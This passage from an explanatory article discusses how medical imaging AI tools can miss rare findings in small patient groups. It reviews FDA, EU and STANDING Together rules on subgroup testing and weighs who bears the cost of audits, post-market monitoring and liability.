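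The recommendations define groups by people's characteristics. These include diagnoses, but nearly all of the examples are demographic or social, and none is a property of a lesion. The search for unexpected gaps could include clustering the images, which might reveal a type of nodule the tool handles poorly. The recommendations set no minimum number of cases. If a group has no data, developers should explain that its results can't be calculated.

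Alderman and colleagues also point out that a rare characteristic can identify a patient, and they recommend publishing only group totals where that is a risk. But outside researchers need each patient's record to test a combination such as dextrocardia in young women, and the records of patients with such rare combinations are the most likely to identify them.

The FDA's draft also points researchers to guidelines on reporting studies of medical AI, including SPIRIT-AI for trial plans, CONSORT-AI for trial results and DECIDE-AI for early tests in clinics. They help readers judge a study, but following them doesn't make up for a sample that is too small.

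| Rule or standard | Attributes of the finding | Minimum number of cases | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Yes, as severity, subtype and "disease variables" | None ("reasonable numbers") | Recommendations only |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Not named | None | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| STANDING Together | Not named, but developers could find them by clustering | None | Voluntary |

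### Who pays for finding the failures?

When nobody checks, patients pay through late diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Checking moves part of the cost to hospitals or developers.

A hospital usually can't check on its own how accurate a tool is on a rare finding. If it takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and a finding appears in 0.1% of them, it sees about 50 cases a year. It would need two years to collect 100 cases and 20 years to collect 100 from a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

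The missed cases are also hard to find. Suppose a finding appears in 1 in 1,000 scans, and a tool catches 80% of cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the other scans. About one in 4,750 unflagged scans would show the finding, so a hospital would have to reread thousands of scans to find one miss. Comparing the tool with radiologists' reports takes less work, but it can't reveal cases that both missed. If radiologists write their reports after seeing the tool's answer, automation bias will make them agree with it more often than they otherwise would.

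Evans and colleagues suggest turning their method into a routine audit. A group of hospitals could add known cases of a rare finding to normal reading lists and count how many the radiologist and the tool catch together. Fifty cases of free abdominal air from several hospitals would give a result within months. The hospitals would have to add the cases slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, so that radiologists didn't start expecting them.

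Developers are better placed to combine results from many hospitals, but American rules rarely require them to. The FDA says it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It can require a plan for new types of device and for those that need full approval. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but this depends on someone linking the harm to the device. If a cancer is found a year after a missed nodule, the doctor may never check what the software showed.

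Some hospitals both develop and use their own AI models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for such models at academic hospitals. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that Congress should neither regulate them like commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

Liability could push developers and hospitals to test more, but a patient with a rare finding would struggle to prove a case. The radiologist who signed the report can argue that colleagues miss such findings too. The developer can argue that its tool only assists the radiologist and that one miss doesn't make a product defective. Evidence that the tool does badly on such cases may be spread across ten hospitals with one miss each, with no one compiling it.

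A revised EU directive that treats software as a product may make product liability claims easier for patients. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and will let courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one. According to the US FDA's draft guidance, telling users about a tool's serious weakness in some patients may not be enough to control the risk. A developer that knows its tool misses part-solid nodules might therefore have to fix the tool or narrow its approved use, not just add a warning to the manual.
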